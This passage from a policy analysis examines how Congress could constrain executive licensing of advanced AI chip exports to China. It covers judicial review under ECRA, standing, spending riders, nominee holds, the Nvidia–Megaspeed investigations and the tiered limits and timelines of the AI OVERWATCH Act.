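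In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), the Ninth Circuit reversed that order by two votes to one. Judge Ryan Nelson started from the rule that nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. The Administrative Procedure Act gives that consent, and ECRA withdraws it for export controls. That June, the government announced in the Federal Register that the injunction was no longer in effect.

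The State Department's half of the change raised a different problem, because a 1989 amendment to the AECA bars courts from reviewing the "designation" of items as weapons. Judge Robert Whaley, dissenting, thought that Congress had protected only decisions to add items to the list. Congress had treated removals separately in 1981, when it required 30 days' notice before each one. The majority read "designation" to cover removals too, so the bar also protected officials who loosened controls. A drafter who wants courts to review only the loosening of controls has to write that distinction into the law.

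ECRA requires the president to tell two committees in advance about any change to the export regulations and to explain it. But the section sets no minimum notice period, and the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act also covers this duty. The Ninth Circuit judges treated reports to Congress as separate from lawsuits, and rejected the government's claim that requiring a report implies that courts must stay out. Congress can therefore require reports and also allow lawsuits.

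Vivian Dong, a lawyer at a nonprofit that litigates over technology safety, thinks the courts are more open to challenges than this case suggests. In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026), she points out that judges can still stop an agency that acts "contrary to a specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory". She argues that ECRA's ban on license fees is such a prohibition, so a court could hear a challenge to the government's share of Nvidia's China sales. She adds that ECRA does not block constitutional claims.

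Dong's argument is compatible with the Ninth Circuit decision, because the states had sued only under the Administrative Procedure Act. But her theory offers little help against an ordinary loosening of controls. BIS broke no clear prohibition when it moved the H200 to case-by-case review, because ECRA contains none on that subject.

Past complaints about the exemption came mainly from exporters. A National Academies study of the old export act describes proposals to remove it so that companies could challenge Commerce's decisions, which critics called arbitrary. *Judicial Review of Export Control Determinations*, by Pinkert and Blanford, also analyzes reform proposals. Congress nonetheless kept the exemption when it wrote ECRA in 2018.

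### Who can show an injury

Even without the exemption, a plaintiff needs "standing", which requires a concrete injury that the government's action caused and a court can remedy. An importer who pays a tariff meets all three conditions and can prove the loss with a receipt. If a chip sale strengthens China's military, the harm falls on the whole country, and courts do not grant standing for a harm that everyone shares equally.

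The companies that pay the government's 25 percent charge have standing but little reason to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the government could respond to a loss in court by refusing the licenses. Similarly, Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, said in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) that Nvidia and AMD had "agreed" to the earlier 15 percent arrangement, though other exporters would eventually sue if such fees became routine. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they sued the company and asked only to see its records.

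Dong argues that many others could sue. The table pairs some of her candidates with the main obstacle each would face.

| Possible plaintiff | Claimed injury | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei | Lost sales in China | Would be asking an American court to protect Chinese industry |
| Cloud companies with Chinese customers | Customers buy chips instead of renting them | Many depend on Nvidia for supply |
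| American AI developers | Stronger Chinese competitors | Hard to trace a lost sale to one license |
| Chip buyers outside China | Longer waits or higher prices | Must prove that sales to China caused them |
| States that tax Nvidia's profits | Lower tax revenue | Winning would end the charge and leave the sales alone |

Her strongest plaintiffs are probably the American chip buyers, because supply is tight and a delayed order is easy to document. But her case depends on the claim that BIS would not have issued the licenses without the payment, and that a ruling against the payment would therefore also end the harm the licenses cause. The administration could respond by issuing the same licenses for free.

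Members of Congress rarely have standing to sue. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that six members who had voted against a law letting the president cancel individual spending items could not challenge it, because they had lost some of Congress's power but had suffered no personal injury. A year later the Court struck down the same law in a case brought by New York City and others who had lost money because of it.

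A whole chamber has a better claim to sue than individual members do. In 2020 a federal appeals court let the House sue over money that President Trump had moved to the border wall, because the Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation. The Supreme Court later set that ruling aside because the case had become moot. The House would find it harder to use the same theory against a chip license, which spends no appropriated money. The majority party would also have to support the lawsuit.

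### Writing a limit that a judge can apply

ECRA's licensing section, as printed in the U.S. Code, provides that the commerce secretary "shall" establish a licensing procedure that carries out the act's policy. A judge could at most order the secretary to have a procedure. By contrast, a judge could apply a rule such as "The Secretary shall deny any application to export a chip with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more to a company headquartered in China" by reading the chip's specifications and the buyer's address.

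A statute providing that BIS "shall deny" a license must also require exporters to get one. Exporters apply for a license only when BIS requires it, so BIS could otherwise avoid the mandate by dropping the requirement or creating an exception to it. The statute should also define terms such as "headquartered" and specify whether the rule covers subsidiaries and rented computing power.

If Congress adds the new rule to the part of ECRA that covers export controls, the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act will apply automatically, so the drafter has to add an exception for the rule and state that the government consents to be sued over it. Limiting the exception to approvals that violate the ban would keep BIS's other licensing work exempt, including decisions to tighten controls.

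Congress can copy the right to sue from other licensing laws. The U.S. Code's *Judicial review* section for ocean thermal energy plants, which generate power from temperature differences in seawater, lets anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by a license decision sue within 60 days. These suits go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The section also treats people who took part in the licensing proceedings as aggrieved. That last rule would not work for chips because BIS handles applications in private.

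Congress cannot give everyone standing to sue, because the Constitution requires a real injury, but it can authorize suits by groups likely to have one. American chip customers are a natural choice, since BIS's January 2026 rule already makes exporters certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. A customer whose order was delayed could ask a court to cancel a license that rested on a false certification. Congress could also authorize suits by competing chip sellers.

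A statute that names the court for challenges keeps companies from spending years in the wrong one. In a case described by Judge Thomas Griffith, Commerce punished Micei International for alleged export violations. The company followed the department's instructions and appealed directly to the appeals court in Washington, which held that the case belonged in a district court and transferred it there. The toy companies in *Learning Resources* won in a district court, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case because only the Court of International Trade could hear it. The justices could still strike down the tariffs because other importers had sued in the trade court.

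The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can check licenses that no private party will see. Congress could require it to compare a sample of approvals with the statute every year and publish the number of violations. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but it cannot stop a license. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not give the head of GAO power to carry out a law, because Congress can remove that official. A statute that suspended licensing whenever GAO found a violation would probably fail for the same reason. GAO's findings would still help a plaintiff who has standing but lacks evidence.

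### Secrecy, delay and deference

The government would first object on grounds of secrecy. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks reviewed the first license for H200 sales to China and warned that it endangered national security. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026), disclosure rules kept them from giving details. A rival or a customer would know even less, and a 60-day limit could pass before anyone learned the license existed.

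Congress could require BIS to publish the chip model, quantity and destination country when it approves a sale, and count the 60 days from publication. Judges can read the rest in private, as they do in other security cases. Competitors would learn something about exporters' sales.

Delay is the more serious problem. The lower courts that ruled against the IEEPA tariffs in 2025 also suspended their own rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The government therefore kept collecting the tariffs until the Supreme Court decided, more than a year after Trump announced the first ones. Refunds could repair much of that damage, but a court cannot bring back chips already running in a Chinese data center.

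A statute can keep a license from taking effect until a few weeks after publication and can set a deadline for the court's decision. The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market sent all challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, and both that court and the Supreme Court ruled within nine months of enactment. But waiting periods hurt lawful exporters, and companies could sue just to slow a competitor. Limiting lawsuits to violations of the statutory ban would reduce the risk of such suits.

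Judges also tend to defer to the president on national security. The Ninth Circuit judges noted that some earlier courts had refused to hear disputes over the Munitions List, treating them as political questions. The Congressional Research Service observes that courts have traditionally given presidents some deference on tariffs, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, may weaken that deference. *Learning Resources* suggests that deference has limits when the dispute is about what a statute means, but judges are much less likely to second-guess a president's finding that a sale serves national security. If a ban includes a waiver based on such a finding, the waiver will be its least enforceable part, so Congress should limit how often the president can use it and how many chips each waiver covers.

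A court also cannot easily make an unwilling administration enforce a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025. Three days later President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he then extended that order several times. Even so, Apple and Google kept the app out of their American stores for nearly four weeks, until the attorney general assured them they would not face penalties. Companies take such risks seriously because a later administration might still seek penalties. A chip ban that applies directly to the exporter, with heavy fines and a long period in which the government can impose them, would give Nvidia's lawyers a reason to refuse a sale that the current president was willing to allow.

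## Using money, must-pass bills and investigations

Courts can enforce a limit only after Congress has enacted it, which usually means getting it past the president. Congress improves its odds by attaching the limit to a bill the president needs, such as one that funds the government. Committees can also demand records and question witnesses without legislation.

### Spending bans and how presidents got around them

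A rider is a policy condition attached to a spending bill. Many riders bar an agency from using money for a stated purpose. They bind the agency because federal employees cannot lawfully work on something Congress has refused to pay for. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime to knowingly overspend or spend without an appropriation, although the government has apparently never prosecuted anyone under it.

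The best-known riders are the Boland Amendments, which limited President Reagan's support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The first, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing" that government. The administration kept paying the contras and said its purpose was to stop Nicaragua from arming guerrillas in El Salvador. Congress then capped the money at $24 million. In October 1984 it barred those two agencies, and any other "involved in intelligence activities", from giving the contras any military aid.

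Reagan's aides evaded the ban by having staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, take over the operation, on the theory that the council was not an intelligence agency. They also found money that Congress had not appropriated. Saudi Arabia gave the contras about $32 million, and Oliver North, a council aide, passed on several million dollars from secret missile sales to Iran. By the time the scheme became public in November 1986, Congress had changed its mind and approved $100 million in new aid.

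The limits on moving prisoners out of Guantanamo Bay held up better. Dreeben and colleagues write that House Republicans won them in 2011 by threatening a government shutdown, in a deal that also cut spending by more than $38 billion. Congress kept renewing the ban on bringing prisoners to the United States, and President Obama obeyed it. He had promised in 2009 to close the prison within a year, but 41 men were still there when he left office.

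President Obama did break a weaker condition, which required 30 days' notice to Congress before a prisoner transfer. In May 2014 his administration sent five Taliban prisoners to Qatar without that notice, in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier. GAO later concluded that the Defense Department had illegally spent at least $988,400 on the transfer, but the prisoners were already gone and nobody faced a penalty.

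The contras needed cash, which other people could supply in secret. Moving a prisoner to American soil requires government planes, guards and a jail, so it would be hard to hide. A chip license is more like the prisoner transfer, because only the government can grant one and committees can obtain the records.

### A rider for chip licenses

Congress gave BIS about $190 million for fiscal 2025, roughly what Nvidia earned each week from the H200 and related chips in China in its latest reported quarter. Cutting BIS's overall budget would weaken enforcement as well as licensing. Congress could instead pass a rider that bars the use of any money to approve exports to China of chips above a stated performance level.

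Congress has stopped an agency from processing a class of applications before. Federal law lets people who have lost the right to own guns, usually because of a felony conviction, ask the government to restore it. Since 1992, a rider in annual spending laws has barred the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) from acting on requests from individuals. In *United States v. Bean* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not grant these requests in the agency's place. The rider worked for more than 30 years, until the Justice Department moved the task in March 2025 from ATF to other officials, whose budgets the rider did not mention.

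A president could treat a chip rider the same way and move the licensing to another office, or he could drop the license requirement for the chips, leaving BIS with nothing to process. To prevent both, a drafter should cover money provided by "this or any other Act," apply the ban to every federal official, and prohibit removing or waiving a license requirement as well as approving a license. The drafter should also specify what happens to licenses BIS has already issued, because exporters will rush to apply before the ban takes effect.

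A rider normally lasts for one fiscal year, so permission to sell would return if Congress stopped renewing it. But appropriators tend to copy old riders into each new bill, and stopgap funding laws usually carry them forward, which gives an advantage to whoever gets a rider enacted first.

Money is a weaker tool for making an agency act, because the executive can decline to spend it. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funds must ask Congress and release the money if Congress does not agree within 45 days. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has called the law unconstitutional. In 2025 the administration asked to cancel foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money expired before the 45 days were up.

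Even if Congress doubled the budget for catching chip smugglers, the administration could leave the new jobs empty. Dreeben and colleagues describe two remedies proposed by the law professor Samuel Bagenstos. Congress could withhold money for something the president wants until the agency has spent the neglected funds, or it could cut to $1 the salary of any official who impounds money. The first would suit the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Congress could hold back part of the commerce secretary's office budget until the bureau had filled a set number of enforcement jobs. The salary cut is riskier, because in *United States v. Lovett* (1946) the Supreme Court struck down a rider that stopped the pay of three named officials, calling it punishment without trial.

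Refusing to fund a department is a cruder check with a mixed record. In 2026 Democrats withheld their votes from the Department of Homeland Security to force changes in immigration enforcement. Its funding lapsed for 76 days, and the law that ended the lapse did not include the changes. Dreeben and colleagues still count this as friction because it widened divisions among Republicans. Few members would try it over chip controls, because the bill that funds BIS also funds the National Weather Service and the FBI.

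### Holds on nominees

The Senate must confirm the officials who run BIS, and a single senator can delay a nominee by refusing to waive time-consuming procedures. In 2021 Republican Senator Ted Cruz used such holds on dozens of State Department nominees to demand sanctions on Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. Senate leaders eventually promised him a vote on his sanctions bill, which failed in January 2022 when it received 55 of the 60 votes it needed, with 44 against.

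Cruz got a vote that leaders had wanted to avoid, which is about as much as a hold can achieve. Republican Senator Tommy Tuberville blocked hundreds of military promotions for most of 2023 over the Pentagon's abortion travel policy, but gave up with the policy unchanged.

Holds have since lost much of their force. In the fall of 2025 the Republican majority changed Senate practice so that one vote could confirm a large group of nominees below Cabinet rank, including the heads of bureaus like BIS. A majority of the Banking Committee can still refuse to advance a BIS nominee until the nominee makes commitments on licensing, but the committee loses that leverage once the nominee is confirmed.

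### The GAIN AI Act

The annual defense bill lets members pass policies that could not survive a veto as separate bills. Congress wrote the 1997 computer controls, the 1998 satellite transfer and ECRA into defense bills. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), argues that President Trump wants the defense money too much to veto a bill over chip provisions. Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 defense bill over other issues, but Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

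The White House can still get a provision removed before the bill reaches the president. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill containing the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Republican Senator Jim Banks and supported by Elizabeth Warren. The act would have required companies to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy such chips in large quantities, reportedly backed it.

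Nvidia argued that the act would solve a nonexistent problem, because sales abroad did not deprive American customers. White House officials pressed Congress to drop it. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, discussed export controls with Trump and then met members of the Senate Banking Committee, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Huang opposed the act, but Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that American companies should "have the best and the most and first", which was the act's stated purpose.

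The House had not included the act in its version of the defense bill. A small group of congressional leaders negotiated the final text, which they released on December 7 without the act. The next day Trump announced the H200 sales to China.

Negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill in private, and the two chambers then voted on the whole bill, so no member had to vote against the act. A provision is more likely to survive negotiations if both chambers have already passed it, because negotiators in a formal conference are not supposed to remove text that both versions contain. However, leaders often avoid a formal conference, and then the rule does not apply. The president's attitude also matters. The same bill put limits on American investment in Chinese technology companies into statute, and the administration had not fought that provision.

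BIS's January 2026 rule serves part of the dropped act's purpose by requiring a certification about American orders, but the administration can remove that requirement without Congress.

### The Nvidia investigations

In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Huang was the target of a Chinese spy operation. They suspected Alice Huang, an unrelated Chinese businesswoman with whom he had a close relationship, of working for Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to a letter to the administration published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The Justice Department was reportedly investigating whether the company had diverted chips to China.

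Huang acknowledged the relationship, resigned in mid-November and returned as chief executive 11 days later. Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he had never given her confidential information and did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation and said it had no reason to think national security secrets had leaked.

On December 1, two House committees questioned Huang under oath for more than 11 hours. He said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had run on the company.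 He referred many questions to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, whom the committee interviewed the next day.

In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but he stopped denying diversion in the House interview. Two days later, he told a public Senate Banking Committee hearing that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

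The Commerce Department came under as much pressure as Nvidia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to testify before the Banking Committee and then backed out. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said he was prepared to compel him to testify, according to ABC News' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026). Scott also told the department to keep its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and summoned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. After further negotiation, Lutnick agreed to appear on December 17.

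On December 3 the committee authorized Scott to issue a subpoena if Lutnick missed that date. The motion came from Republican Thom Tillis and passed by voice vote without audible opposition, according to Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*. A subpoena needs no presidential signature, so Republicans could act against a Cabinet secretary without needing the votes to override a veto.

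### What the official reports had missed

BIS did not generally require a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore until its November 2026 rule, so Megaspeed's purchases would have left little trace in the license records that committees can demand. The annual report that Congress created in 2025 would not have covered Megaspeed either, because it covers only buyers in countries under an arms embargo. Even so, Republican Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce to investigate the company a year before the scandal. His letter to Lutnick, Cotton (2025), described near-empty offices and a Malaysian data center where American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes.

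Licensing reports also omit the decisions an agency avoided making. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly in November that Treasury, Defense and State had all wanted trade restrictions on Megaspeed. Only Commerce could impose them, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*. Unnamed insiders told CBS News that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators had turned to the FBI (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, 2026). Lutnick's spokesperson reportedly called the account false.

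BIS can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed and voluntarily stopped selling to the company in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records. Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, notes that this helps Huang's defense and hurts Lutnick's. Scott has asked Commerce for a list of every "is informed" letter sent since January 2025.

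The most significant disclosure may concern how BIS writes its rules. Democratic Senator Andy Kim said at the public hearing that Teter had testified in a closed interview that Commerce let him help shape export rules before it issued them, and that he had shared drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. If Kim's account is accurate, the largest exporter and some of its Chinese customers saw drafts of rules that BIS could issue without asking for public comment.

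Journalists uncovered much of this before any committee did. Congress added testimony under oath, an order to keep records and a threat to compel cooperation. The pressure may also have affected policy, since BIS issued its stricter rule on overseas data centers three weeks after the first Times report.

Some of the suspicions remain unproven. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Lutnick was sent a classified memo about Alice Huang that circulated before Trump's mid-May trip to China. During the trip, Reuters reported that Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. But Commerce had granted some H200 licenses months earlier, and the timing does not show that anyone ignored the memo.

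### Contempt and fading attention

A witness who defies a subpoena risks being held in contempt of Congress. The chamber can refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges and does not prosecute officials who withheld information on the president's orders. A law lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas, but it generally does not cover executive officials acting in their official capacity. The House can sue to enforce its subpoenas, but this takes years.

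| Official | Subpoena | When the House got testimony or records |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet Miers, former White House counsel | 2007 | 2009 |
| Eric Holder, attorney general | 2011 | Many records in 2016 |
| Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary | 2019 | Records in 2022 |
| Don McGahn, former White House counsel | 2019 | 2021 |

Ross's case, over the census citizenship question, is the closest to Lutnick's. The House held Ross in contempt in July 2019, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. In every case except Holder's, the House had to wait for a new president. Private witnesses have more to fear, and a company with government customers has good reason to comply with a subpoena. Scott and Warren have said they are open to subpoenaing Nvidia's whole board.

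Hearings can also damage a criminal case. In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North immunity for his testimony about the contras. A jury later convicted him of three felonies, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because witnesses might have drawn on what he had told Congress. If the committees want to question people the Justice Department is investigating over Megaspeed, they should be cautious about offering immunity.

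Congressional attention is harder to sustain than a court case. The House committees' highlights from the Huang transcript mix chip smuggling with questions about his private life. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows Warren objecting to that emphasis and asking why the government had allowed his sales to China. The current House's subpoenas expire in early January 2027, and the next House will have its own priorities. The minority party cannot make up for this alone. In a November letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), the senior Democrats on the two tax committees opened an inquiry into the 25 percent charge on H200 sales, but they could only ask Lutnick to preserve his records.

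Cotton's letter contained most of the reasons to suspect Megaspeed, but it had little visible effect for a year. The inquiry that followed gained its force from a chief executive's relationship, and drafters can't count on that happening again. Congress can still use what the inquiry uncovered. A committee of several departments already decides by majority vote which companies to add to the Entity List, but its decisions take effect only when Commerce publishes a rule. A statute could require Commerce to publish the rule within, say, 30 days of the vote. If Bessent's account is right, that requirement would have cut off Megaspeed without a scandal.

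## Applying the tools to chip exports: the AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act combines most of these tools. It would write limits on chip sales into ECRA, require BIS to certify facts and wait 30 days before licensing chips like the H200 for China, and ban sales of more powerful chips. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on December 18, 2025, ten days after President Trump announced the H200 sales. Members have since rewritten it several times, adding the ban and, in the latest public text, dropping the fast-track vote.

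### Five versions in a year

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) did not permanently ban any chip, and BIS could have licensed even Blackwell for a Chinese buyer if Congress failed to object in time. The committee version of January 21, 2026 added a ban. Democrats on the committee, including Gregory Meeks, backed the bill after an amendment barred sales to China for two years, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026). The vote was 42 to 2, with one member voting present.

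Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren and four colleagues introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), on April 30. In late June, Mast filed an updated text as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. Banks then got the act included in the Senate's defense bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July.

Negotiators had not published a final text by December 5, so the table's last row relies on *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which partly repeats Bloomberg's reporting. The "lock" is the period during which BIS may not change the performance thresholds.

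| Version | Chips that go to Congress | Chips BIS must deny | Resolution to block a sale | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, December 2025 | All advanced data center chips | None | Fast track in the Senate | 18 months |
| House committee, January 2026 | H200 class | More powerful or newer chips | Allowed | 24 months |
| Senate companion, April 2026 | H200 class | More powerful or newer chips | Not mentioned | 24 months |
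| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | H200 class | More powerful or newer chips | Allowed, no fast track | 24 months |
| Reported deal, December 2026 | Other advanced chips | Blackwell class, for at least 18 months | 30-day window | Not reported |

### Which chips fall in which tier

Mast's June text, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is the latest full version available. It sorts data center chips into two groups. BIS may license a "covered" chip for a Chinese buyer after notifying Congress, but it must deny every application for a "restricted" one. A chip belongs to a group if it meets any of the tests in that group's column.

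| Test | Covered | Restricted, whenever marketed | Restricted, if first marketed after January 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 4,800 | 21,000 | 4,800 |
| Processing performance combined with density | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | 1,600 with 21 | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,400 | No test | No test |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 1,100 | No test | No test |
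| Both bandwidths added together | 1,700 | No test | No test |

Performance density is a chip's processing performance divided by its area. A threshold based on it covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system.

The H200 is a covered chip, and Blackwell is restricted. BIS itself set the 21,000 ceiling in January 2026, and the act would prevent the administration from raising it alone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's statement on the markup, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), presents the bill as codifying parts of the H200 rule.

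The date test responds to the way Nvidia designed the H20 around earlier limits. A new chip at 20,000 would pass BIS's current rule, but the act would ban it because it came to market after the cutoff. The act would prevent most such workarounds, though Khawam concludes that it would prevent all of them. The bandwidth tests appear only in the definition of the covered group, so a new chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory, like the H20, could still escape the ban and go to Congress for review instead. Fast memory is especially useful for running models, as opposed to training them.

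The license requirement depends on the buyer's ownership as well as its location. It applies to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, wherever the chips are going. BIS could not satisfy it with a general license that approves a whole class of sales at once. The secretary of state may add other countries under a US arms embargo but may not remove any of the five. The original bill also listed Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". American forces captured Maduro 16 days after the bill was introduced.

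The definitions leave BIS some discretion. The act excludes chips that their makers did not design or market for data centers, and BIS would decide which chips those are. For processing performance, the act uses the definition in the export rules as of January 1, 2026. This prevents BIS from loosening the limit by changing the formula, but it also ties the law to a unit that engineers may abandon, as happened with MTOPS.

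### One H200 license, day by day

The act would first cancel every existing license for covered chips to these countries. BIS would then have to deny each new application within one business day. This requirement would end 14 days after the commerce secretary sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".

Suppose Congress enacts the June text, the secretary delivers the strategy and the freeze ends. Nvidia applies to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, and BIS wants to approve. It must first send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The file has to include four certifications, with the analysis behind each:

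- The license has enforceable terms that keep the buyer from supporting China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations, and the government has no information that the buyer does so.
- The sale will not harm the US defense industrial base, including the supply of chips to Americans.
- It will not harm the American lead in installed computing power.
- It will not harm national security.

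Say the committees receive the file on Monday, April 12, 2027.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | April 12 | The committees receive the file and the wait begins |
| 1 | April 13 | A member introduces a joint resolution against the sale |
| 16 | April 28 | Last day to send the resolution to the president and still leave time for an override |
| 28 | May 10 | The president, having used all the time the Constitution allows, vetoes it |
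| 29 | May 11 | Both chambers must override on this day |
| 30 | May 12 | BIS may issue the license |

The June text stops the license only if Congress "enacts" a resolution within 30 days, which requires the president's signature or a veto override. The president has ten days to decide, not counting Sundays, so opponents of the sale have about 16 days to get their resolution through both chambers.

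Without a fast track, members of Congress who want to block a license need 218 representatives, 60 senators to end debate, and leaders willing to schedule the votes. After a veto, they need 290 representatives and 67 senators. The president can also win by delaying, because BIS might already have issued the license by the time a resolution is enacted on day 31.

The introduced bill would have used the Senate procedure for arms sales, which lets 51 senators pass a resolution. But the committee could still keep the resolution for 10 days, leaving six days for floor votes in both chambers. The laws on Iran and Russia sanctions handled the timing better by barring the president from acting until any attempt to override a veto was over. A chip law could do the same in one sentence.

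The June text also has a mistake in its summer schedule. For files that arrive between July 10 and September 7, the waiting period grows to 60 days, but the clause on resolutions still sets a 30-day deadline. A resolution enacted on day 45 would miss that deadline even though BIS could not yet have issued the license. Because the resolution would itself be a law, it could still block the sale by forbidding it directly, but the bill should not leave that question to the courts.

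Each resolution would cover one proposed export. Because the act has no minimum value, an exporter could not avoid notice by splitting an order. But the administration could send 40 files on the same day, and opponents would have to write 40 resolutions. Congress could address this by letting a single resolution cover every file from a given month.

### The clauses that would bind

The ban on restricted chips is the strongest part of the act. It applies without a vote, a finding or a report, and it has no waiver. A president who wanted to sell Blackwell chips to China would have to persuade Congress to change the law or wait until BIS could change the thresholds. The satellite transfer of 1998 had the same structure and lasted for more than a decade.

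The ban would be harder to enforce than its wording suggests. Mast's text would place the new section in the part of ECRA that Congress exempted from most lawsuits, and it makes no exception to allow suits over the ban. If BIS licensed a forbidden chip, a challenger could cite a clear prohibition, which nobody can do against the H200 sales now, but would still need standing. Exporters' fear of penalties under a later administration would probably deter more sales than lawsuits would.

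For the H200 class, the certifications might matter more than the wait. The introduced bill did not include the clause requiring that the government have "no information" tying the buyer to the military. A place on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies counts as such information, so an official would struggle to defend signing that certification for listed buyers such as Tencent or Alibaba.

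The certification on computing power is even stricter if BIS takes it literally. Every chip sold to China reduces the American lead by some amount, so officials could approve a sale only by interpreting "adversely impact" to mean a large effect. Drafters should either ban the sales explicitly or set a numerical limit, such as a maximum share of China's own annual production.

No one could reject a certification for being poor. The 30 days would start when the committees received it, just as the waiting period for computer exports ran in 2002 even though the Government Accountability Office found the report that triggered it badly supported. Still, the under secretary of commerce would have to give written reasons, which investigators could later compare with internal records.

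Under the freeze, BIS cannot issue licenses until Congress has the strategy, a remedy that the reporting rules for foreign agreements lacked. The strategy has to include demanding analysis, such as an assessment of Chinese chip production in 2026 and 2027 and a judgment on whether China would slow its own chip development if it could buy American chips. But an administration eager to sell could write it in a few weeks, and the act does not let anyone send it back.

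The lock starts on the day Congress receives the strategy, so that date and the length of the lock determine which president can loosen the limits. If the secretary delivered the strategy in mid-January 2027, a 24-month lock would end within days of January 20, 2029, when President Trump's term ends. An 18-month lock would end in July 2028, leaving him six months to raise the thresholds. Reports of the December deal mention a ban of "at least 18 months" but don't explain how it would end, which is the first thing to check in the final text.

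After the lock, BIS could change a threshold if the change posed no harm to national security, BIS consulted the committees and updated the strategy 30 days ahead, and a majority of the Operating Committee for Export Policy agreed. That committee's members come from several departments but all answer to the president, so a majority vote protects against a commerce secretary acting alone but not against a decision from the White House.

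### Chips that Chinese companies rent

The June text would cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia but not a Singapore company that buys chips and rents them to Chinese customers, so Megaspeed would have escaped it. BIS addressed such data centers in its November 2026 rule, but it can repeal that rule as easily as it wrote it. According to Faisal, the December deal adds remote-access language backed by Republican Senator Dave McCormick. If that language bans "significant" use by Chinese companies without defining the word, BIS will define it.

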